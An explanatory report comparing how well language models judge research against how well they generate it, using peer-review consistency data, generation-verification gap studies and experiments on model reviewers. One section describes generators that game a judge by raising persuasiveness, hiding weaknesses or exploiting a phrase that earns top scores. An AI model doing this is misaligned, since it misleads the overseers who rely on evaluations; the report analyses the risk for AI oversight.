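# Do language models judge research significance better than they generate it?

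## What is being compared, and against which standard

Researchers and conferences now use large language models to review papers and rank proposals. Researchers also use them to come up with ideas, run experiments and write papers. A natural guess is that models review research better than they produce it, much as a reader can often spot a weak argument without being able to write a strong one. Whether this guess is right matters for AI alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, because one proposal is to have models produce much of the alignment research and other models criticise it.

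Whether language models judge research significance better than they generate it depends on the standard used and on what "better" means, and the word has at least four meanings here. In both roles, researchers mostly measure models against human experts, who often disagree about the same piece of work.

### Two roles and three qualities

A judge is a model that scores, ranks or criticises research. A generator is a model that produces research ideas, proposals (written plans for research that nobody has carried out yet), or finished papers and results. One model can fill both roles.

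Significance is the overall worth of a piece of research. Judging it mostly means assessing three qualities that contribute to it. Novelty is how far an idea or result differs from the existing literature. Importance is how much a result would matter to its field if it were correct. Soundness is whether the methods and evidence support the claims.

A paper can be novel and sound without being important. Suppose a team wants to know whether the bats in one disused railway tunnel prefer the left wall to the right. The team films the tunnel for three winters, two people independently count the bats in every frame, and the statistics are correct. The paper is sound, and it is novel because nobody has studied the question before, but it has almost no importance. Two reviewers who both read it correctly may still disagree about recommending it if one values careful work and the other values consequences.

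NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, gives its 2026 reviewers the example of a proof that a linear classifier cannot separate classes with a nonlinear boundary. The proof is rigorous and the result is very important, but it is not novel because readers already know it. ICML, a conference of similar standing, told its 2026 reviewers to assess soundness and impact separately, and had them rate soundness, presentation, significance and originality on four separate scales. (ICML uses "significance" to mean importance and "originality" to mean novelty.) AISTATS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) also contain separate questions on soundness, significance and novelty.

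Studies of model judges often don't make these distinctions. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026), for example, compared model and human scores only on the overall rating. A model can match an overall rating while misjudging any one of the qualities that rating is based on.

### Four meanings of "better"

"Better" could mean closer to human experts, so that a model judges better than it generates if its reviews are closer to expert reviews than its ideas are to expert ideas. These two gaps have different units, because the first is between model and expert review scores, and the second is between the ratings experts give to model ideas and to human ideas. We can still compare whether the model is below, level with, or above the typical expert in each role.

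Another standard is distance from chance. A judge choosing the better of two papers by coin toss will be right half the time, so 55% accuracy over thousands of pairs shows real ability, though it is little help with any single pair. Generation has no equivalent baseline, so researchers must choose one, such as the ideas of a much weaker model or the average conference submission, and the answer depends on their choice.

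Another standard is whether the output is useful to someone who acts on it. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, judge abstracts from ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. The model either scored each paper from 1 to 10 or compared papers two at a time, with a rating system borrowed from chess turning the wins and losses into scores. On a sample of 232 papers, the two methods ranked the papers about equally well. But when the researchers set the acceptance line at 6, direct scoring caught only 4.3% of the papers that human reviewers had placed below it, against 66.4% for paired comparison, because nearly all the direct scores lay between 6 and 8. Across all 11,513 scored submissions, neither method was as accurate as rejecting every paper, which is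 right 59.5% of the time. The model was weak by current standards and read only abstracts, but any judge that ranks papers well and places its scores badly will have the same problem. A generator's usefulness depends on how much someone is willing to read, because one excellent proposal among a hundred poor ones is very useful to a laboratory that can find it.

The remaining meaning concerns a single model and needs no human competitor. Let a model write ten proposals, then let the same model pick the one it thinks best. If the ten would average 5 out of 10 with experts, and the model's picks average 5.8 over many such rounds, the model has gained 0.8 from its own judgment. This gain is the generation–verification gap:

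gap = average quality of the outputs the model selects − average quality of all its outputs

A model that picks at random among its outputs has a gap of zero, and one that tends to pick its worse outputs has a negative gap. *Mind the Gap*, a 2024 study of self-improvement, found both positive and negative gaps. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one method of checking gave a relative gap of about 7% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 1.5 and about −6% for the 14-billion-parameter version. The gap also depends on how much the outputs vary in quality, since even a perfect judge gains nothing by choosing among ten equally good proposals. A model with a large gap may still be worse than experts at both generating and judging.

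### How a conference reviews a paper

Much of the evidence on model judges comes from machine-learning conferences, which serve that field as journals serve others. Authors submit a paper without their names on it. Three or four reviewers separately write down its strengths and weaknesses and give it an overall score. The authors reply, the reviewers discuss the paper and may change their scores, and an area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of papers, recommends acceptance or rejection. More senior chairs then make the decisions more consistent across batches. The average score alone does not decide the outcome, although NeurIPS tells reviewers that unanimous assessments are rarely overruled.

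NeurIPS and ICLR reject most submissions. NeurIPS accepted 25.6% of 9,122 submissions in 2021, and ICLR accepted 27.4% of valid submissions in 2026, according to the conference's chairs, as cited in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026). Researchers use ICLR data most often because ICLR also publishes ratings for rejected papers, whereas NeurIPS in 2021 published a rejected paper's reviews only if its authors agreed.

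Researchers who compare a judge with such records use three measures above all.

- Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the item that the reference label prefers. Chance is 50%.
- Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It ignores the general level of the scores, so a judge that adds two points to every paper loses nothing.
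- AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper gets a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with 0.5 as chance. It amounts to pairwise accuracy on pairs made up of one accepted and one rejected paper. When *Style over Substance?* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ICLR 2026, the model put the accepted paper ahead in 71 such pairs out of 100.

All three concern order. Some studies instead measure how close the scores are, which can give a very different result. *DeepInstructor* (2026) covers 112,001 pairs of human reviewers who scored the same paper. Their scores correlated at only 0.18, yet 80% of the pairs were within two points of each other. Scores cluster in the middle of the scale, so two people can give similar scores without agreeing on which papers are good. This clustering also favors a judge that scores every paper near the middle.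 Hatzel and colleagues used data from the shared review system of the main language-processing conferences, where giving every paper 2.5 out of 5 missed the human average by 0.68 points. All six models they tested did worse than that when averaged over prompts.

### The NeurIPS consistency experiments

The organisers of NeurIPS have twice measured how much a decision depends on who reviews the paper. In 2014 the program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, split the reviewers at random into two committees and sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to both. The area chairs knew which papers were duplicates, but the reviewers did not. Cortes and Lawrence later revisited the data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43.

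*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the chairs of the 2021 conference repeated the test on a larger scale. They picked a tenth of the papers at random, recruited twice the usual number of reviewers for each, and split the reviewers between two copies of the paper. This time nobody on the committees knew that a second copy existed. The analysis covers 882 papers, including 118 that were withdrawn after their authors saw the reviews. It counts those 118 as agreement.

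| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Split decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Split decisions if both had decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

A second run of either conference would therefore have replaced about half of the accepted papers. The 2014 figure is imprecise because it rests on about forty acceptances per committee; Cortes and Lawrence estimate that between 38% and a little over 60% of accepted papers would be accepted again. The 2021 figure is more precise, but some authors put more effort into answering the reviews of whichever copy had the higher scores, which may have made the two decisions differ more often.

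Some of the disagreement between committees is harmless because it concerns borderline papers. When Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs the other committee's reviews of split papers, the chairs called the paper borderline in 48% of their answers, stood by their own committee's decision in 45%, and conceded that the other committee was right in 7%. The share of split decisions falls from 23.0% to 16.0% if papers that the area chairs had marked as movable are counted as agreements. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite verdicts.

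The two committees agreed least about which papers were best. They picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentation, and only three papers were on both lists. This matters for anyone who hopes that a judge will pick out the few outstanding papers, because human choices of that kind are the least stable labels in the data.

Much of the disagreement between reviewers seems to be about importance. In 2014 reviewers also marked whether a paper might have a major impact, and those marks correlated at only 0.27 between the committees, half the correlation for the main score. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that two scientists assessing the same review comment agreed on whether it was correct 86% of the time and on how significant it was 60% of the time. Some of that gap arises because the scales offered two options for correctness and three for significance. Correcting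 for chance agreement with Cohen's kappa removes the gap, while correcting with Gwet's AC1 leaves most of it. Alignment researchers also agree little about the value of work in their field.

Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how much of a score is personal. They treated each score as a sum:

score = quality that all reviewers see + leniency of this reviewer + this reviewer's own opinion of the paper

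The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correction for leniency, half of the remaining variance is opinion that the other reviewers do not share. Reviewers in other fields also disagree. A 2010 review of 48 studies of journal reviewers, which *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) cites, found an average kappa of 0.17, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

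Whether peer review has become less consistent since 2021 depends on which scores are compared. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, estimated from the final scores of ICLR papers that two committees would have disagreed on 20–25% of decisions between 2017 and 2025, with no robust trend. This estimate is probably too low, since the same method underestimated the disagreement actually measured in 2021 when Huang assumed four reviewers per paper, the usual number that year. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, analyzed first-round scores, which reviewers give before seeing each other's opinions. By their estimate, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper fell from 0.27 at ICLR 2023 to 0.19 at ICLR 2027, while the number of reviewed papers grew eightfold. In their simulation of the 2027 conference, new reviewers would accept 47%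 of the same papers again, compared with 32% for a random draw. They also found no trend in final scores, so the two studies are compatible. Reviewers' first impressions have become noisier, but discussion masks the change in the final scores.

### What ceiling this puts on a judge

The simplest measure of a judge, how often it matches the conference's decisions, is nearly worthless when most papers are rejected. In the 2021 experiment, the two committees agreed on 77.0% of the papers. Rejecting everything would have matched a committee on 77.3%, because the committees accepted only 22.7% on average. An accuracy of 77% on such papers is therefore no evidence of skill. Overlap among accepted papers is more informative. A judge that accepts as many papers as a committee, half of them the same ones, has done as well as a second committee of experts.

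Noise in review scores limits how well any judge can predict them. Suppose that each committee's average score is the quality all reviewers see plus an independent error. Then the scores of a judge that knew this shared quality exactly would correlate with one committee's scores only at the square root of the correlation between the two committees. For NeurIPS 2021, that limit is √0.586, or about 0.77. Huang and Zhou made a similar calculation for ICLR 2025 and got a ceiling of 0.815 for any judge that tries to predict the average of a paper's four or so reviewers. A single human reviewer, scored against the average of the others, reached 0.445. A model can therefore fall well short of that ceiling and still predict the panel's average better than a typical member does.

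The same reasoning works for pairs. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, drew on 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences and found that two independent reviewers preferred the same paper of a pair 61.0% of the time. If scores follow a normal distribution, two readers whose scores correlate at r will order a random pair the same way with probability

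1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

so 61.0% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34. A judge that knew the shared quality exactly would then correlate at √0.34, or 0.58, with a single reviewer, and would agree with that reviewer on about 70% of pairs. On labels of this kind, a judge with a pairwise accuracy of 65% has covered most of the possible distance from a coin toss, and it is already ahead of a human colleague.

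These ceilings limit agreement with reviewers, which is different from being right. If reviewers share a prejudice, the calculation counts it as quality, and a model can raise its score by learning it. Consistency is not a sign of merit either. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers by their number of references, which would agree perfectly but choose badly. *APRES* (2026) found committees of models to be more consistent than the NeurIPS committees, but that does not show that the models chose better papers. Arbuzov and colleagues shifted simulated scores in the way that real scores shift during discussion, without adding any information about the papers. For ICLR 2024, this raised the correlation between reviewers from 0.17 to 0.27 but lowered the share of selected papers that deserved selection from 62.8% to 59.6%. Later citations measure importance independently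 of the reviewers, but they have their own faults.

Noise in human ratings also lowers models' measured performance as judges, but not as generators. To grade a generator, researchers usually compare the average rating of many model ideas with the average rating of many human ideas. Differences between individual reviewers largely cancel in these averages, and the remaining noise widens the margin of error without favouring either side. A judge has to match the experts on each paper, so noise in the experts' ratings reduces its agreement with them, and collecting more papers does not help. Raw agreement figures therefore make models look like worse judges than they are, and the fair comparison is with how well a second human expert agrees with the same ratings.

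## Why checking might be easier than producing, and when it is not

The expectation that models judge research better than they generate it comes largely from computer science, where finding an answer is often much harder than checking one. For example, recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product is practically impossible, but anyone who has the primes can check them in a split second by multiplying. Cook (2024) points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that internet security depends on this difference. The difference is smaller for Sudoku. Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that a solver has to try many candidates, while checking a filled grid is trivial.

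Anyone who can check solutions to such a problem can also solve it slowly, by testing candidates until one passes. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) concludes that the gap between checking and solving lies in the effort this search takes. The P versus NP question is whether a cleverer method can always avoid the search. NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and it includes factorisation and Sudoku. Because these examples come from a class defined by easy checking, they are not evidence that research belongs there too.

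Formal mathematics comes closest, because a program can check every step of a formal proof. Even there the check covers only soundness. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Flood and Harvest*, used a short script to generate and verify this identity:

Γ(½)²/π + (e^(iπ) + 2)(φ² − φ)(−2ζ(0)) = exp(1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …)

Every factor on the left equals 1 and the right side equals 2, so the statement is just 1 + 1 = 2. A proof checker accepts it as readily as an important theorem. Li and colleagues also studied an idealised generator that has access to a perfect validity checker and to a literature containing only some of the valuable statements. They proved that the checker does not widen the range of cases in which the generator can learn to produce everything valuable and nothing else. Only examples of valuable work help with that. They calculated that, in one family of hard cases where the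 literature contains half of the valuable statements, a generator that produces only finitely many worthless statements can be guaranteed to cover a quarter of the valuable ones. The guarantee rises to three quarters if the generator may keep producing worthless statements indefinitely, even if only rarely.

### Where research departs from the analogy

Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to check: people agree on what counts as right, a check takes seconds, many answers can be checked at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and the check ranks answers instead of only passing or failing them. Judging a research proposal usually fails at least three of these conditions (agreement, speed and close tracking of quality).

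Research has no agreed test of importance. NeurIPS committees, for example, agreed only weakly about papers' potential impact. Research also has many acceptable answers, which makes it easier to produce one but not to judge one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compares this to darts, where a bigger board is easier to hit but its exact edge can still be hard to draw. Anyone can produce two networks with different structures by giving them different numbers of links, but checking whether two large networks drawn by someone else differ in structure may take a lot of work. Similarly, a model can write a passable proposal by staying close to familiar designs, while a judge must assess whatever proposal it is given.

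A proposal also has no results yet. Wei notes that a hypothesis may take moments to propose and years to test. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies a small version of this problem, in which an AI agent has written several machine-learning programs and must choose one to run for hours. The paper proves that a judge who predicts the outcome from the programs and the task description can never beat the best decision those inputs support, however long the judge reasons, because only running something adds evidence. The proof doesn't depend on the judge being a machine, so it applies equally to a human reviewer of a proposal.

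Some flaws are hard to find. A reviewer who spots an error can usually show it to others, but finding none is much weaker evidence that the work is sound, because there may be an error in a step that nobody examined. The reviewer also has to follow the author's choices, including the bad ones, while the author can keep to familiar methods.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* argues informally in the other direction, that checking should have a larger advantage for creative work because having to be both good and new makes the producer's search harder. This is plausible for qualities a reader can see on the page, but novelty is not one of them, because checking it requires a literature search that can also be long.

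### The formal gap between generation and verification

*Mind the Gap* defines the generation–verification gap a little more generally than the previous section did. The model gives each of its outputs a weight w, which may be simply 1 for "keep" and 0 for "discard", and the gap is the average quality after weighting minus the average quality before. If u is the quality of an output, a line of algebra turns this into

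gap = covariance of w and u ÷ average of w

Any positive correlation between the weights a judge gives to answers and their quality raises the average quality. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right, and the same model, acting as judge, keeps 70% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. Even with this poor judge, 48% of the kept answers are right, up from 40%.

*Mind the Gap* tested models from 2024 or earlier, so its experimental results may not hold for newer ones. When models judged their own outputs, a relative version of the gap grew steadily with the compute used to pretrain them, for at least some methods of checking. But the gap was close to zero on trivia questions, and only the largest models gained anything on Sudoku. One explanation for the trivia result is that a model that lacks a fact can neither produce nor recognise it.

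Later work complicates that explanation. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and tested them throughout training. The models could tell right answers from wrong ones before they could produce the right ones, and the gap mostly closed with further training. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed the same order on real stock prices and basketball scores. A zero gap on trivia may therefore mean only that the models had learned most of the facts either well or not at all. Models trained on a changed answer switched to producing the new one but still accepted both as correct. A research judge with this weakness would accept a finding that later work had overturned.

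Davidson and colleagues distinguish these factual gaps from computational ones, like factorisation, and aesthetic ones, where people recognise great prose they could never write. Judging the significance of research involves all three, and the aesthetic part is the hardest to measure. The gap can also be negative, when a model can solve a problem but still misjudges someone else's answer to it. *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) was an early test of this. Training also changes the gap. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), small models that practised checking their own solutions became much better at it, and also better at checking other models' solutions.

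### Noticing a flaw and explaining it

Picking the best answer takes only a score, but a critic of research also has to say what is wrong. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained the same models on three separate tasks: summarizing one aspect of a text, judging whether a summary has a flaw, and describing the flaw. In one of their examples, the summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the story is set in a video game.

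They put the abilities on a single scale by asking what each adds to the model's output:

- Generation (G) is the average quality of one output.
- Discrimination (D) is the average quality when the model writes several outputs and keeps the one it rates least likely to have a flaw.
- Critique (C) is the average quality when the model writes a critique of each output and keeps the one whose critique a human finds least damaging.

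Most of the measurements used two outputs at a time. D and C were both higher than G, except where a model could not do the task at all. D was higher than C for summaries and a type of logic puzzle, so on those tasks the models could sort good outputs from bad ones better than was possible using their written critiques. The reverse was true for addition and a reading-comprehension test. On summaries, the difference between D and C stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest.

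Saunders and colleagues take this as a sign that models have relevant knowledge they do not put into words. They also give a more mundane explanation, that a model might recognise a careless writer's style and mark the summary down without finding a flaw in it. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because a human filters the critiques but not the discriminator's scores. Still, people who had the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone.

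These models are four years old, so the sizes of the gaps no longer describe current systems, but the distinction still matters. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found something similar inside a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Among 1,452 wrong answers, the model's internal activity predicted with an AUROC of 0.92 whether it would go on to detect the error, compared with 0.66 for its stated confidence.

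Saunders and colleagues also warn that evaluation is not always easier than generation. For example, evaluating a plan to solve climate change raises hard questions of economics, and answering those may require predictions about the climate, so breaking the problem into parts never yields a part that is easy to check. Jan Leike, a co-author, has nevertheless argued that evaluation is easier than generation in alignment research.

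### How much a weak judge can add

This calculation is the author's own illustration. Suppose a generator writes many proposals, and their true quality and the judge's scores are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve) with correlation r. The chance that the judge picks the better of two proposals is then 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. This is the previous section's formula for two readers, with true quality in place of the second reader. A pairwise accuracy of 60% gives an r of about 0.31, and 77% gives about 0.75.

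Now let the judge choose one proposal out of ten. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score is that far above the average score. Its quality is on average only r times as far above the average quality:

expected gain = r × 1.54 standard deviations of quality

For 100 candidates, 2.51 replaces 1.54. Lee and colleagues prove both formulas and identify the second as the breeder's equation, which geneticists use to predict how much a trait improves when breeders select for it.

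| Pairwise accuracy | r | Gain from the best of 10 | Gain from the best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| 77% | 0.75 | 1.15 | 1.88 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.54 | 2.51 |

Gains are measured in standard deviations of the generator's own output. With a judge that is right 60% of the time, the average pick is as good as a proposal at the 68th percentile of that output, and with one that is right 77% of the time, it is as good as a proposal at the 88th. A single human reviewer asked which of two papers has the higher shared quality is right about 70% of the time, by the previous section's estimates. So a judge can be clearly less accurate than a human reviewer and still improve a generator's results.

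The judge with 60% accuracy adds 0.8 points when the quality of the proposals has a standard deviation of 1.7 points on a 10-point scale, but only 0.1 when the standard deviation is 0.2. Making up for a weak judge takes many extra candidates. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge with 61.5% accuracy needs 907 candidates to match what a judge with 79.4% accuracy gets from eight.

In these formulas, r is the judge's correlation with true quality. An accuracy of 60% against single reviewers understates how well the judge tracks that quality, because individual reviewers are noisy. With the reviewer noise that Bao and colleagues measured, a correlation of 0.31 with one reviewer implies a correlation of about 0.53 with reviewers' shared view of quality, provided the judge's errors are unrelated to the reviewer's personal opinions. The gain from choosing among ten candidates would then be 0.82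 standard deviations instead of 0.48.

A judge's overall correlation with quality can overstate how well it chooses among candidates for the same task. That choice depends on the correlation among those candidates, which can be much lower. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score answers to 5,000 user prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall but at 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, because much of the overall agreement was about which prompts tend to get good answers. Choosing the best of four answers by GPT-5's scores recovered 21% of the possible gain. The normal model predicts 27%, and ties probably explain part of the shortfall, since GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in two thirds of comparisons. A judge of research proposals could likewise achieve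 a decent overall correlation by recognising strong research areas, yet be little help in choosing among ten proposals for one project.

In *Sampling headroom is not selection gain*, Jiang, Lu and Gao (2026) derived the same law, that the judge recovers a share r of the possible gain, and tested it on generated videos. Correlation explained 63% of the variation in how much the judges recovered, so the formula is only a rough guide. Judging seems to be harder still when one candidate is right and the rest contain errors. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), judges of AI research agents were less accurate when they had to pick the one sound piece of work from several flawed ones than when they compared it with a single alternative. Some of that drop occurs simply because each extra candidate gives the judge another chance to be wrong.

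Pairwise accuracy can also reward the wrong choice. Lee and colleagues give the example of one program that always scores 0.6 and another that scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and zero otherwise. The second wins more often, but the first scores almost twice as high on average. Ambitious research often has the opposite pattern, with many failures and a few very large successes, so a judge that picks the likelier winner of each pair will tend to reject it.

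### When the judge shares the generator's blind spots

Choosing among proposals helps only if they differ in ways the judge can detect. If a model writes ten proposals that all rest on the same mistaken assumption, even a perfect ranking won't remove it. If only some rest on it, a judge built on the same model may share the assumption and prefer those proposals. In both cases, accuracy measured on human papers overstates how well the judge will do on the model's own proposals.

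Several experiments suggest that models are worse at catching errors when they check their own output. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that fourteen open models could correct an error that came from someone else but failed to correct the same error in their own output 64.5% of the time on average. Adding the word "Wait" removed most of the effect, so part of it is habit rather than inability. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), which used questions about medical images, models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even when they weren't told who had written them.

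Adding judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) notes that a wrong answer that gets past a judge once tends to get past it again, and past other judges too. The normal model can illustrate the size of the effect, though the calculation is again this report's own illustration. If ten judges each have 60% pairwise accuracy and their errors are independent, averaging their scores raises accuracy to 75%. If their errors correlate at 0.5, averaging raises it to only 63%, and adding more judges never takes it past 64%.

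A different model may miss different errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest of the other models were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the advantage may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

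### When candidates aim to please the judge

Choosing among ten finished proposals exploits a judge's errors only mildly, because the generator wrote them without regard to the scores. Even so, the winner's score overstates its quality. With the 60% judge, the winner scores 1.54 standard deviations above average, but its true quality is only 0.48 standard deviations above average.

The pressure grows when a generator revises its proposals until the score rises, or when developers train it on the score. Suppose the score is the sum of a proposal's quality and persuasiveness, and an hour of work adds either 0.1 to quality or 0.3 to persuasiveness. A generator that maximises the score will spend every hour on persuasiveness. The score will rise while quality stays the same, or falls if the generator persuades by hiding weaknesses.

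The same process can make the judge less accurate even if the judge itself doesn't change. If quality and persuasiveness are unrelated and vary equally across proposals, this judge picks the better of two proposals 75% of the time. If persuasiveness comes to vary three times as much as quality, the figure drops to 60%. Testing the judge on papers that weren't written for it cannot reveal this drop. In *Mind the Gap*, models repeatedly improved themselves by selecting their own outputs, but the gains stopped after two or three rounds, and later rounds mostly selected for the judge's errors. Saunders and colleagues describe the same danger with human judges, since a model trained on the approval of people who don't check carefully may learn to produce answers that look good but contain systematic flaws.

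Selection alone can have this effect if there are enough candidates. Suppose one proposal in a thousand contains a phrase that earns the top score regardless of the quality of the rest. The chance of getting at least one such proposal is 1% among ten candidates, 63% among 1,000, and more than 99% among 5,000. The gain from selection rises with the number of candidates at first, as the formula predicts, and then falls almost to zero.

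## Comparing model reviews with conference records

The most direct way to test a model judge is to have it score papers that a conference has already reviewed and compare its scores with the recorded ones. With ICLR's public records, researchers can do this for thousands of papers, for a few cents to about 30 cents per review. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026), a study of 7,083 submissions to ICLR 2024, separates three claims that such a test might support: that a model's average score is close to the human average, that its score for each paper is close to the human score for that paper, and that it ranks the papers in an order similar to the human ranking.

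### Accepted, rejected and outstanding papers

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 300 submissions to ICLR 2026. ICLR had accepted 100 for a talk (the "oral" papers, which it considers the best), accepted 100 as posters and rejected 100. The researchers matched the groups by topic, removed the decisions printed in the PDFs and turned off web search. Each model then reviewed every paper once, with the same instructions.

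All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones. GPT and Claude gave accepted papers a median rating of 6 and rejected papers a median of 4, while Gemini's medians were 8 and 6. The study's significance test compares every accepted paper with every rejected one and counts the pairs in which the accepted paper scored higher. Dividing this count by the total number of pairs gives the AUROC. The published counts and p-values fit 100 accepted and 50 rejected papers, which is half the stated sample. Assuming those sample sizes, the AUROC is 0.79 for GPT, 0.75 for Claude and 0.69 for Gemini. The average human rating reaches 0.92, but it is not a fair benchmark because the area chairs could see those ratings when they made their decisions.

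Even the models' figures may be too high. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) points out that the public PDF of an accepted ICLR paper is the final version, revised after the reviews. A model may therefore rate accepted papers higher partly because their authors have already improved them.

None of the models rated oral papers higher than posters, whereas the median human rating was 6.5 for oral papers and 5.33 for posters. This is weak evidence that models cannot recognise outstanding work. Human ratings helped decide which papers became orals, and two human committees at NeurIPS 2021 barely agreed on which papers deserved special presentation. The models' ratings were also coarser. The scale ran from 0 to 10 in steps of two, and no model gave a 0 or a 10, so each paper got one of at most four ratings. Each paper's human rating was an average across several reviewers,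 so it could take many more values.

### Where models draw the line

Models' ratings differ much more in harshness than in how well they separate accepted from rejected papers. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, six models reviewed the same 150 papers. Four of them rated 80% to 99% of the papers "weak accept" or higher, while Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet rated 7% to 17% that highly. ICLR accepted just over a quarter of submissions in 2026.

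Results for journal articles are similar. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four models review 200 articles already published in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and 17 other journals. About three quarters of the reviews recommended major revision or rejection. The share ranged from 17.5% for one model to 100% for another, whose recommendations were therefore no help in telling the articles apart.

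Anyone with past conference records can easily correct a wrong acceptance line by moving it until the model rejects as many papers as the conference does. When Huang and Zhou did this with GPT-4o-mini, its agreement with the human verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.046 at the fixed line of 6 out of 10 to 0.288. But moving the line doesn't improve a poor ranking, and in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* the rank correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. The lowest values may come partly from models that give nearly all papers similarly high scores, which leaves little of a ranking to compare.

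Hatzel and colleagues found that model reviews of language-processing papers from 2025 matched human reviews only to a limited degree, though reasonably well in the best case.

### Confident wording

*Style over Substance?* reports one of the best results for a model judge. It covers 504 papers from ICLR 2026, with 12 accepted and 12 rejected from each of 21 subject areas. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores had an alignment of 0.882 with human scores, compared with 0.835 between human reviewers. The human figure is too high to be an ordinary correlation, which Arbuzov and colleagues put at 0.27 or less for two ICLR reviewers' first scores in recent years. The measure probably rewards scores that are close together, which a judge can partly achieve by staying near the middle of the scale. The AUROC of 0.71 depends only on the order of the scores, and is close to the values for the three models on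 the 300 papers. *Style over Substance?* also converted Sonnet's scores into probabilities of acceptance, which had a mean squared error of 0.215, compared with 0.250 for always answering 50%. Sonnet's scores therefore contain some information about the decisions, but not a lot.

The study's main experiment tested whether wording alone changes the scores. Claude Opus 5 rewrote every paper four times, with instructions not to change the scientific content. One version imitated the English of a native writer and another that of a non-native writer, both without grammatical errors. The other two differed in how confident they sounded. For example, where the confident version has "poses a clear methodological challenge", the cautious one has "appears challenging". Six models then reviewed the versions separately.

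Native or non-native English made almost no difference, with average scores at most 0.1 points apart. To make sure that the test could detect such a bias, the researchers told three of the models to give weight to linguistic style. Those models then preferred the native version 2.2 to 6.8 times as often as the other one. Confidence mattered for all six models without any such instruction:

| Judge | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Only the confident version accepted | Only the cautious version accepted |
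|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

In the remaining cases the two versions got the same score. "Accepted" means a score above 4.5. Gemma and Qwen rarely changed their verdict because they scored nearly everything well above 4.5.

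Cautious wording lowered the models' scores more than confident wording raised them. All six models scored the cautious versions below the original papers, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above them. Reviews of the confident versions were also more favourable about methodology, theory and contribution, though none of these had changed.

The effect is probably smaller for ordinary papers, because the cautious versions contained 13.6 hedging expressions per thousand words, about nine times as many as the originals. Some of the penalty may be reasonable, since authors who write that a result "may" hold are claiming less than authors who write that it holds. The cautious versions also scored lowest of the four on an automated check of factual consistency (0.895, against 0.965 for the confident ones), so the rewriting may have changed their content slightly.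 No people reviewed the rewritten papers, so the experiment doesn't show whether human reviewers would have been less easily swayed.

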